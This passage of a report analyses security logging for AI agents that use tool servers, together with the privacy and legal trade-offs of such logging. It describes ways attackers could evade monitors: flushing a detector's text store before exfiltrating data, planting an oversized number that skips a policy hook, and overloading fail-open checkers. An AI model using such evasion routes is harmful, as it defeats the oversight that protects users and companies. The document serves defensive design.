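Keeping a random sample saves storage but is particularly bad for finding slow attacks. Suppose an attack spans five sessions, each with one weak sign, and the company keeps a random 10% of sessions. The company has a 41% chance of keeping at least one of the five, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of keeping them all. In the earlier example, all five weak signs were needed to reach the alarm threshold.

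A company that has to sample could keep every session of a randomly chosen 10% of users. It would have complete records of about one in ten single-account attacks, but its records of attacks across several accounts would still have gaps.

Deleting old records has a similar effect. If an attacker plants a false note in an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in March, a 30-day log contains the resulting theft but not the planted note. A cause can also come many steps before its effect within a single run. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an outdated memory record that enters at step 3 and causes a failure at step 18.

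Live detectors also discard old data. The version of AGATE that Zhang and colleagues tested stores up to 20,000 pieces of text from what the agent has read, with at most 512 from any one source, and deletes the oldest first. About 40 long documents are enough to replace everything stored before them. An attacker could therefore have the agent open a secret file, read that many documents, and send the file's contents after AGATE has deleted the text it stored from that file.

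Keeping metadata for longer than content is a sensible compromise. At 1 KB a call, a year of metadata takes up 73 GB, about the same as 18 days of content at 4 GB a day. Months later, an analyst could still find that the same account had read a file and then sent an email, but might not be able to find out what the email contained.

### Missing and mismatched records

Even a log with unlimited storage will miss calls if servers fail to send their records. If each of the three servers in the conference theft had an 80% chance of sending its records, independently of the others, the log would contain all three calls only 51% of the time.

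Calls to servers on the user's own machine are a common gap, because they bypass the gateway unless the company routes them through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 ways an agent can act. A gateway for remote servers reliably covers one of them, or three if local servers are also routed through it. The gap is smaller than these counts suggest if most calls go through the gateway, but an attacker can choose one of the uncovered ways.

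A small software fault can also open such a gap. Shaw found that the hook skipped the policy check if a call contained a whole number of about nine quadrillion (2⁵³) or more. In strict sessions, the hook blocked the call without recording a decision. In lenient sessions, which are the default, it let the call through, and only a counter of missing records went up. An attacker could easily plant text telling an agent to include such a number. Shaw also altered the software to drop arguments before the policy check. In 97 of 217 cases, the decision stayed the same, and only comparing the recorded request with the original call revealed the loss.

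A company can look for missing records by comparing the log with a list of its servers, but such lists go out of date quickly. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 464 public MCP servers in one scan and found that 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Servers inside companies may last longer, but a network scan can't find those that run locally.

Padilla's testing software also had to support both the current way of connecting to remote servers and an older one that some servers still use. Mixed versions complicate monitoring. For example, a gateway that relies on the tool name in the July 2026 header won't find it in requests from older clients.

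Records that do arrive may not match. Claude Code and Codex both log every session by default, but according to TraceLab their logs differ in structure and in how they count tokens. Codex records how long a tool ran, while for Claude Code the researchers had to calculate this from timestamps. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five cooperating agents that all use OpenTelemetry but write separate logs and don't yet pass trace context to each other.

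Without a shared identifier, an analyst has to match records from different servers by their timestamps. Suppose the analyst looks for emails sent within five seconds after a file read. If the two servers' clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds in either direction, the search has to run from 30 seconds before the read to 35 seconds after it. That window is 13 times as long, so it will contain about 13 times as many unrelated emails.

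### Do the records explain what happened?

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested how much of an agent's telemetry a language model needs to diagnose a fault. In most of their artificial examples, an agent must update one record in a database. Early in a faulty run, some component picks a reference to the wrong record. Every later step works correctly, but on that record, and a final check reports the error. The main set has 216 faulty runs and 96 correct ones.

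Zhu and Pu gave five models records of the same runs at different levels of detail. With full records, the models detected faulty runs almost perfectly and found the step that caused the fault in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. With only the fields that fit common OpenTelemetry conventions, they still detected faulty runs with an F1 score of at least 99.5%, but found the cause in at most 0.5% of cases. They nearly always picked the step where the damage became visible. Records with tool arguments but no results did no better. When Zhu and Pu removed only the content of the agent's decisions from the full records, no model found any causes.

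The near-perfect detection scores probably don't apply to attacks. The faulty runs ended with a failed check, but the conference theft ended with a message that the mail server had delivered the email. An attacker wants every step to succeed, so a monitor can't rely on error messages.

Finding the cause is more similar in the two cases. In the theft, the visible damage is the email and the cause is a post that the agent read seven seconds earlier. An investigator whose log omits the posts would be in much the same position as the models with restricted records. Real attacks may be even harder to trace, since attackers can disguise the cause. On 218 real failed runs from another collection, the models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of runs with full records, and in none after Zhu and Pu removed the content.

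Models may also name a cause when the evidence is insufficient to identify one. Zhu and Pu made pairs of faulty runs with different causes but identical visible records, and instructed the models to report when they couldn't determine the cause. On the more detailed records, Claude Opus 5 still named a cause 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 did so 87.5% of the time, and two other models always did. A security team that followed such an answer might shut down a server that wasn't at fault.

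### When the central system fails

Operators of a gateway that checks every call must choose whether calls go ahead when the check is unavailable. Son's gateway refuses all calls if its language model fails, so one fault halts every agent that depends on the gateway. Shaw's system lets calls through with an alert by default, so an attacker who can crash or overload the checker can also switch off the protection. The choice can differ by tool, because it is usually acceptable to read a calendar without a check but not to send a file to a stranger.

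A gateway may be easy to overload. Son's handles waiting calls in order of arrival, so one busy agent can delay the checks for all the others. Limiting each agent's calls reduces this risk, but an attacker who controls many agents could still cause delays.

Collectors, the programs that gather records and pass them to the central log, have a similar weakness. If the log is unreachable, a collector has to store the records, slow the agents down or discard some records. At seven calls a second, a 4 MB buffer would hold more than an hour of Son's brief records, but only about 30 seconds of calls at 20 KB each. A monitor that receives no records during an outage raises no alarms, which looks the same as a quiet day, so the central system should raise an alert when a host or server that normally sends records goes silent.

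A second checker can guard against some faults, but only those it doesn't share with the first. Shaw's system evaluates each call with two separate policy programs and returns no decision if they disagree about which rules the call breaks. Shaw introduced 343 small errors, one at a time, into these programs and their shared code, and 66% made the two disagree on at least one test call. But five errors in the shared code changed both programs' answers in the same way, and only test cases with human-written answers exposed them.

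Someone who breaks into the central system could read the log, delete the evidence of many attacks at once, or quietly add an exception to a rule for every agent in the company. Hosts should therefore keep a few blocking rules of their own that still work if the central system is down or under an attacker's control, such as never sending a credential to an unknown address.

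## What does a central log reveal, and can less be collected?

The records that let an analyst connect a file read with an email also show what employees did all day, and nearly all of those employees did nothing wrong. A thief who copied the central log would see all of this activity, not only the attacks.

### One employee's day

Suppose an accountant's desktop assistant connects to six tool servers. The company uses shared accounts for maps and web search, so those two services can't tell its employees apart. An invented day might leave these entries:

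| Time | Server | Entry in the server's own log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 08:52 | Calendar | The accountant moves a 10:00 team meeting to 15:00 |
| 08:54 | Maps | Someone at the company wants to reach 40 Mill Street by 10:00 |
| 11:40 | Web search | Someone at the company searches for "methotrexate tiredness" |
| 12:15 | Payroll | The accountant downloads three payslips |
| 12:21 | Web search | Someone at the company searches for "combine credit card debts" |
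| 14:05 | Chat | The accountant's agent reads all messages with one manager since March |
| 14:20 | Files | The accountant's agent saves `complaint-draft.docx` |

Each entry reveals little by itself. The building at 40 Mill Street has a clinic but also a dozen offices, and people download payslips for many reasons. But the central log has the accountant's name on all seven lines, so an employer reading it would probably conclude that the accountant has arthritis (which doctors often treat with methotrexate), is in debt and is preparing a complaint about the manager. If the log includes content, the employer could also read the draft, which the accountant may never send. Some of these conclusions could be wrong, since the accountant may have looked up the drug for a parent, but a wrong belief about someone's health can also do harm.

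The log also contains the manager's messages, even though the manager never used the agent. This is typical of agents, because a tool often returns far more than the task needs. Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *AgentPrivArena* that one read can return both relevant and protected information, and that both can then stay in the agent's context.

In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model can infer about people from their agents' MCP calls. They invented 1,000 people, each with 17 attributes such as citizenship, religion and phone number. An agent did four tasks for each person, on travel, health, shopping and career learning, using real tools from 25 servers. Another model had to guess all 17 attributes from some or all of the recorded calls.

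| What the guessing model received | Attributes it got right |
| --- | --- |
| No calls, only the list of attributes | 17.97% |
| One server's calls | 24.24% |
| All calls in one task | 26.25% |
| All calls in four linked tasks | 32.77% |
| One task, tool names and order only | 14.53% |
| One task, tool names, order and results | 24.54% |
| One task, tool names, order and arguments | 27.71% |

With four linked tasks, the model got between five and six of the 17 attributes right, compared with about three by guessing. Linking tasks helped more than joining servers. When Duan and colleagues compared the same tasks, using calls from all servers instead of one added 3.09 percentage points, while using four tasks instead of one added 6.52.

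The model got only 35 of 16,000 names, phone numbers, email addresses and government identifiers right. This does little to protect employees, because their names are already in the central log. From a single task, the model got religion right half the time, though some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses. The cheapest of the four models tested cost about $46 for all 4,000 tasks, or roughly one cent each, so an employer or thief could afford to profile everybody in a log.

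The model did worse than guessing when given only tool names and their order, which looks encouraging for logs that keep only metadata. However, the traces in this test had no timestamps, and a few months of dated records would also show when someone starts work, goes to appointments or is off sick. The people and their requests were also artificial, and the model that planned each task had seen the person's full profile, so real requests may contain more or fewer clues.

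*ToolMinimize* (2026) lists "cross-tool aggregation" among the privacy threats from agents. In this threat, someone combines fragments from several calls into a profile that no single call exposes. A security team that joins logs does the same, even if it has no interest in the profiles.

### Who would want the log?

Thieves would want the central log partly for the passwords in it. If the host recorded the conference theft in full, the log would contain another copy of the stolen API keys. It would also hold the results of every database query and the text of every file that any agent had read, all searchable in one place.

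Employers will be tempted to use the log for purposes other than security because they already have it. A company that set it up to detect data theft could also use it to find out who takes longest to write a report or who has been looking for another job. An employee who expects this may stop using the company's agent for anything personal, or switch to a private one that the security team can't monitor.

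Lawyers can demand records in a dispute. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing the company over copyright wanted them as evidence. The users in those conversations were not parties to the case. Lawyers in a divorce or dismissal case could likewise demand a company's agent log, and only records the company never collected or has already deleted are safe from such a demand.

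### What redaction did to real evidence

The obvious remedy is to remove personal data from the records. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the records are still useful afterwards. They introduced seven kinds of fault, such as delivering the wrong customer's records, into three workflows that processed data about invented customers. They did not study attacks. In one case, the request was for customer A's 64 records, but the output contained 16 of customer B's.

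In the main test, scripts without a language model carried out 240 runs, 210 of them faulty. Xu and colleagues prepared 15 versions of each run's trace. A rule-based program read each version and proposed a repair, and the researchers reran the workflow to check the output. They also tried to identify the requested customer from the trace, using a list of 32 candidates. The table shows eight versions.

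| Version of the trace | Correct output, of 210 faulty runs | Customer's full identifier or email recoverable, of 240 runs | Customer the single best match, of 240 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 210 | 240 | 65 |
| Redacted by text patterns | 140 | 163 | 225 |
| Personal fields deleted | 140 | 226 | 221 |
| Cleaned with Scrubadub, an open-source tool | 210 | 240 | 153 |
| Cleaned with Presidio, an open-source tool | 184 | 235 | 202 |
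| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms that change with each run | 210 | 0 | 0 |

In 20 of the faulty runs, the output was correct even without a repair. Redacting by text patterns and deleting personal fields each lost 70 of the 210 successes and still left most customers identifiable. Deleting the fields that identified each record's owner made a wrong owner impossible to detect. But in the wrong-customer case, the requested customer's email address remained, encoded, in a notification, and the matching program decoded it.

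Redaction even made the right customer easier to identify. The complete traces often named other customers too, so several candidates tied for the best match. Redaction removed many of the other names but left enough of the right one, sometimes just a fragment, to break the tie.

The last two versions in the table did much better. In the comparison-facts version, a trusted program compares the values before the trace leaves the organisation and reports only the result, for example that none of the records belong to the requested customer. In the pseudonym version, the program replaces each customer's identifiers with a code that stays the same throughout one run, so the recipient can make the comparison.

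Pseudonyms were slightly more useful than comparison facts to a second repair program, which Xu and colleagues wrote independently. On a separate set of 42 faulty runs, the program succeeded in all 42 with complete traces or pseudonyms, 39 with comparison facts and 28 with either kind of redaction. Someone who chooses comparison facts has to predict which comparisons will matter, whereas pseudonyms let the recipient make other comparisons later.

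Neither version is anonymous. An attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs. This was true for all 15 versions of the trace, including the one with only metadata. Removing seven counters stopped this attack, and the rule-based program's repairs still worked. The zeros in the table may understate what leaks, because Xu and colleagues designed the pseudonyms to replace the same forms of identifier that their matching program looked for. A customer's nickname in a free-text note, for example, might be neither replaced nor detected.

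In a repeat of part of the test, a small language model operated the workflows. Redaction again hid all 36 faults that involved the wrong customer, while the matching program identified the customer in 113 or 137 of 144 runs, depending on the kind of redaction. With comparison facts, the rule-based program found all 36 faults and the matching program identified nobody.

### Do detectors need the text itself?

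The information that detectors need most also reveals the most about people. The detectors Zavrak tested did far better with content than with metadata, and in tests by Duan and colleagues, nearly all the clues about the user came from the arguments and results of tool calls.

Storing messages as embeddings (lists of numbers) instead of text can still expose their contents. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) warn in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of agent privacy, that attackers can invert embeddings to recover text. An organisation should therefore protect the embeddings much as it would the original messages.

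Comparison facts are more promising for some attacks. In the conference theft, the host could report that the recipient's address appeared in a social media post but not in the user's request, and that the email's body came from a file on the private list. Those two facts record links in the provenance graph without the data itself. Such facts would not help with an attack that depends on what a message means, such as a reply containing false information. Xu and colleagues tested only faults, so the value of these facts for detecting attacks is a reasonable guess that they did not measure.

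### Matching values without storing them

A hash also lets an analyst compare values without seeing them. Suppose the attacker's address in the conference theft is `drop@example.net`. The host finds the address in the post and stores its hash, and the mail server stores a hash of the recipient's address. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Value | Plain hash | Keyed hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
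| `drop@example.net`, from the post | `5be1` | `c07d` |
| `drop@example.net`, recipient of the email | `5be1` | `c07d` |
| `drop at example dot net` | `91f4` | `2ab8` |

The codes in the first two rows match, so an analyst can see that the recipient's address came from the post. This only works if the software extracts the address before hashing it, because a hash of the whole post would not match a hash of the address.

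A plain hash gives poor protection because anyone can compute it. A thief with a staff directory could hash all 1,000 addresses and look for matches in the log. Phone numbers are no safer, because a modern graphics card can hash more than a billion a second and so can try all ten billion ten-digit numbers in less than ten seconds.

A keyed hash mixes in a secret key before computing the code, so the thief can't test guesses without the key. Anyone with the key still can, so the security team should keep the key away from the log and restrict who may use it. Every source must use the same key for the codes to match. This is practical within one company but not with outside operators, unless the company's gateway computes the codes for them.

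The third row shows the main weakness, which is that rewording the address changes the hash completely. Software can remove simple differences, such as capital letters, before hashing, but neither hashing nor AGATE's text matching can match a paraphrase to the original.

Equal codes also reveal patterns. If half a department's emails go to one code, that code probably belongs to the head of the department. Changing the key for every session prevents anyone from following a code across sessions, while codes within one session still match. Because linked tasks added so much to the guesses of Duan and colleagues, this should remove much of the profiling risk. But it would also hide an attack that reads a file in one session and sends it in another.

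New keys don't remove every link between traces. Xu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell that two traces concerned the same customer and the same input. With the same codes in all runs, the AUROC was 1.0 in all three workflows. With new codes for each run, it was 0.875, 0.5 and 0.963. Other clues, such as hashes of the original data left in the metadata, may explain why two scores stayed high, but the team didn't isolate their effect.

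### Keeping the content on the user's device

The host already has the content, so it can run the detector and send only alarms to the central log. *AegisMCP* (2025) proposes intrusion detection for MCP agents on edge devices, which are computers close to the user rather than in a data centre. If the detector is accurate, the security team never sees records of ordinary work like the accountant's.

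If laptops send only alarms to the central log, the team misses weak signs that point to an attack only when combined across devices. When five laptops each record one sign too weak for an alarm, the log stays empty. The team also can't search old sessions for a newly discovered attack unless the laptops have kept them, and an attacker who controls a laptop can suppress its alarms. A daily message with the number of sessions checked would at least let the team notice a detector that had stopped working.

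The host can also reduce what reaches the servers. Wang and Zhang tested a checker that lists the personal information an agent has read, then decides before each outgoing message whether to allow it, make it less specific or block it. Across 389 tasks and five models, agents disclosed protected information in 46.8% of tasks without the checker and in 17.8% with it. Telling the agent to respect privacy reduced the figure only to 43.0%. The checker barely reduced the usefulness of the agents' work, from 2.60 to 2.59 on a three-point scale.

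Such a checker reduces the data that the servers can record and that a thief could steal from them. However, it doesn't change what the agent reads, so a host that logs every tool result would still have the private data. Wang and Zhang's checker was GPT-5.4, which runs on its provider's computers. To do the checking on the device, the host would need a smaller local model, which might make more mistakes.

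### Opening the content after an alarm

Hosts could keep each session's content encrypted for a few days while the central log receives only metadata. When the metadata triggers an alarm, two people would have to agree before anyone could read that session. The security team could then investigate an attack without being able to browse everyone's conversations.

False alarms reduce the privacy gained by opening a session's content only after an alarm. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 employees and 100 false alarms a day, the average employee would have a session opened every ten working days. An attack that looks normal in the metadata would also never trigger the alarm needed to open its content.

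Comparison facts and keyed hashes would make better triggers than tool names alone. The approval could also cover only the suspicious calls instead of the whole session. To investigate the conference theft, an analyst would need the post, the file name and the email, but not the accountant's medical searches from that morning.

Short retention limits how much a thief or a court can obtain at once, but also how far back an investigation can go. Anthropic's investigators took ten days to map the espionage campaign, so with seven-day retention some early evidence would have disappeared while they worked. An alarm should therefore stop the deletion of related records. If nobody notices an attack until after the records are deleted, the company has only the metadata that it keeps for longer.

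### The legal position in December 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to these logs because records linked to an employee's account are personal data, as are records about customers whose emails an agent reads. Two of the law's main principles are data minimisation and purpose limitation, which Lahjouji and Colaco sum up as collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. The GDPR also limits how long a company may keep data in a form that identifies people.

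The GDPR accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. A company can therefore justify a security log, but the possibility that data might be useful one day is a weak argument for recording everything. If the company later wants to use the log to rank its staff, it will need to justify that separately.

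EU countries can add their own rules on monitoring at work, so no single answer covers the whole EU. *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) concerned an employer that had read a worker's private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights said that courts judging workplace monitoring should ask, among other things, whether the employer warned the worker in advance, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A company would find it harder to defend a log of full conversations if it could detect the same attacks with comparison facts.

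The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which would affect logs that use keyed hashes. They must still agree a text with the European Parliament, so the existing rules apply for now.

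The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to keep logs for "high-risk" systems, which include certain AI used in employment, education and access to essential services. An agent that screens job applications would probably count, but an assistant that summarises conference posts would not. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

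Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives nearly the same rule for companies that develop these systems. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

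None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| System | Logging duties start |
| --- | --- |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment or education | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
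| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires records of events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, not a transcript of everything. It sets a specific minimum list only for certain systems that identify people by their biometric data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Technical standards may eventually give more detail, but by October 2026 the EU had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

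### When one law says keep and another says delete

A recruitment agent might read a candidate's email and find a remark about a disability. From December 2027, the employer will have to keep the agent's log for six months, but the GDPR forbids keeping the remark longer than necessary. The employer can probably meet both requirements by logging that the agent read email 4,107 and rejected the application under rule 12, and deleting the text of the email sooner. But if the candidate claims discrimination, the remark may be essential evidence, and the employer must then preserve it.

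The amended AI Act also lets the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems, order a company under its supervision to keep data the office needs to check compliance, even if that data is due for deletion. A company that deletes content automatically therefore needs a way to exempt particular records without switching off deletion for everyone.

In a tamper-resistant log that uses a hash chain, deleting one person's record looks the same as an attacker deleting evidence. The usual solution is to chain only the hash of each record and store the content elsewhere, so the company can delete the content without breaking the chain. The company should also mix a long random number into each hash and delete that number with the content, or someone could still confirm a guess about what the record contained.

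Employees may sometimes want the records kept. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026), a German-language article on proposed GDPR changes, mentions Uber drivers who used their right to see their data to defend their rights as workers. It also reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the changes would weaken employees' data rights. The accountant might likewise need the agent's log to prove that a manager had sent abusive messages, though the company could provide those messages without letting the manager read the rest of the log.

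### When the servers belong to different companies

A company can set rules for its own log but can't demand records from the operators of a social media platform or a mail service. Those operators might share some information if it didn't expose their customers.

The simplest option is to share attack indicators, such as the address that received stolen data or the hash of a malicious tool description. Security teams have long exchanged such indicators for ordinary network attacks, often in standard formats that their software can load automatically. After one company reported `drop@example.net`, every participating mail server could block it. This requires sharing little personal data, but attackers can evade the block by switching to a new address or by changing one word in a tool description, which changes its hash. Participants also need to check reports, since a false one could make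 everyone block an innocent business.

Sometimes companies want to know which customers or sessions they have in common. Suppose the posts company has a list of users who saw a malicious post, and the mail company has a list of users who then wrote to a suspicious address. Private set intersection finds the names on both lists without revealing the others. One version works like this:

1. Both companies turn each email address *x* into a number *H*(*x*), using the same public method.
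2. The posts company chooses a secret number *a*, computes *H*(*x*)ᵃ for each address and sends the results. The mail company does the same with its own list and secret number *b*.
3. Each company raises the numbers it receives to its own secret power. Because (*H*(*x*)ᵃ)ᵇ = (*H*(*x*)ᵇ)ᵃ, an address on both lists ends up as the same number.
4. They compare the final numbers. A match identifies a shared address, while the other numbers remain unreadable.

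All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes the secret powers impractical to work out. In a toy example, the prime is 23, the address is the number 3, and the secret powers are 5 for the posts company and 7 for the mail company. The posts company computes 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13, and the mail company then computes 13⁷, which leaves 9. In the other order, the mail company computes 3⁷, which leaves 2, and the posts company then computes 2⁵, which also leaves 9.

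The method doesn't check either list for false entries, so the mail company could enter all its customers to find out which of them had seen the post. The method also can't match people who use different email addresses for the two services, and a match on a person doesn't show that both events came from the same session.

Trace IDs would be much better for matching sessions. If the host sends trace context, both servers already have the same random ID for the request. The ID is too long to guess, so the companies could compare plain hashes of the IDs from suspicious calls. But the companies could also use these IDs to join their logs without telling the user. The Model Context Protocol proposal on trace fields says only that they may include correlation IDs and that developers should follow existing guidance on handling data. A gateway could replace the trace ID with a different one for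 each outside company and keep a list of which IDs match. The companies then couldn't join their logs on their own, but the gateway's operator could still help with an investigation.

### Training a detector together

Several organisations can also train a detector without pooling their logs, an approach called federated learning. Each one trains a copy of the detector on its own sessions and sends only the detector's internal numbers to a coordinator. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to organisations with more data, and sends back the result for another round of training. If a company with 900 sessions gets 0.2 for one of these numbers and a company with 100 sessions gets 0.6, the average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24.

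Averaging detectors trained on separate logs suits employers, because each has complete sessions from its own hosts. A company that has never been attacked could benefit from the experience of one that has. The method suits tool servers much less. The file server and the mail server each hold a different part of the same session, as in the earlier example of two worlds, and averaging their detectors can't recover the connection between those parts. The operators would first have to match their records, for instance by trace ID.

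The model's numbers can also reveal information about the sessions used to train it. A dishonest participant can send numbers that train the shared detector to ignore that participant's attacks. Adding random noise to the numbers reduces the privacy risk but makes the detector less accurate.

Researchers know these methods mainly from other fields:

| Method | What has been tested on agents or their traces | What is known from elsewhere |
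| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata only | Detection by Zavrak; profiling by Duan and colleagues | Widely used in network monitoring |
| Redaction and pseudonyms | Repair of faults, mostly in scripted runs, by Xu and colleagues | Network researchers replaced internet addresses with consistent keyed codes as early as 2002 |
| A check before data leaves | 389 tasks by Wang and Zhang, with a hosted checking model | Companies already scan outgoing email for sensitive data |
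| Opening content after an alarm | No known test | Similar approval rules protect other sensitive records |
| Shared attack indicators | No known test across tool servers | Routine in network security |
| Private set intersection | No known test | Related methods check passwords against lists of leaked ones |
| Jointly trained detectors | No known test | Researchers have tried them on network traffic |

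The gaps fit a wider pattern of little research on operations. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents and related systems, up to March 2026, and counted 12 on defences, 11 on attacks and 10 benchmarks, but only three audits and two papers on operations. Methods for sharing records are most useful to people who run systems every day, so it isn't surprising that few researchers have tested them on agents.

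### The case for more data and the case for less

The security case for collecting content is strong. An attack such as the conference theft violates the victim's privacy far more than a well-guarded log does, and metadata alone may not reveal the attack. Without content, an investigator may also be unable to explain what happened. Zhu and Pu found that their models could no longer locate the cause of a fault without it. Nobody can record the missing text later, after a new kind of attack is discovered.

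The privacy argument for collecting less depends on attacks being rare, which they probably are. At the attack rate assumed earlier, the company with 1,000 employees would have one attacked session among 100,000. A central log of full content would also store the other 99,999, including searches about illness and drafts that nobody sent. If someone stole the log, the security team's data collection would have caused a bigger leak than most of the attacks the team was trying to detect.

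The privacy case for collecting less seems stronger for a general-purpose assistant. Its host can keep the content briefly and send only comparison facts, keyed codes and alarms to the central log. The security team will miss some attacks this way, particularly ones that unfold slowly or depend on the meaning of a message. Collecting full content is easier to justify for an agent with one narrow job and dangerous permissions, such as changing DNS records or paying invoices. Its log is unlikely to contain anyone's medical searches, and a single missed attack could be very expensive.
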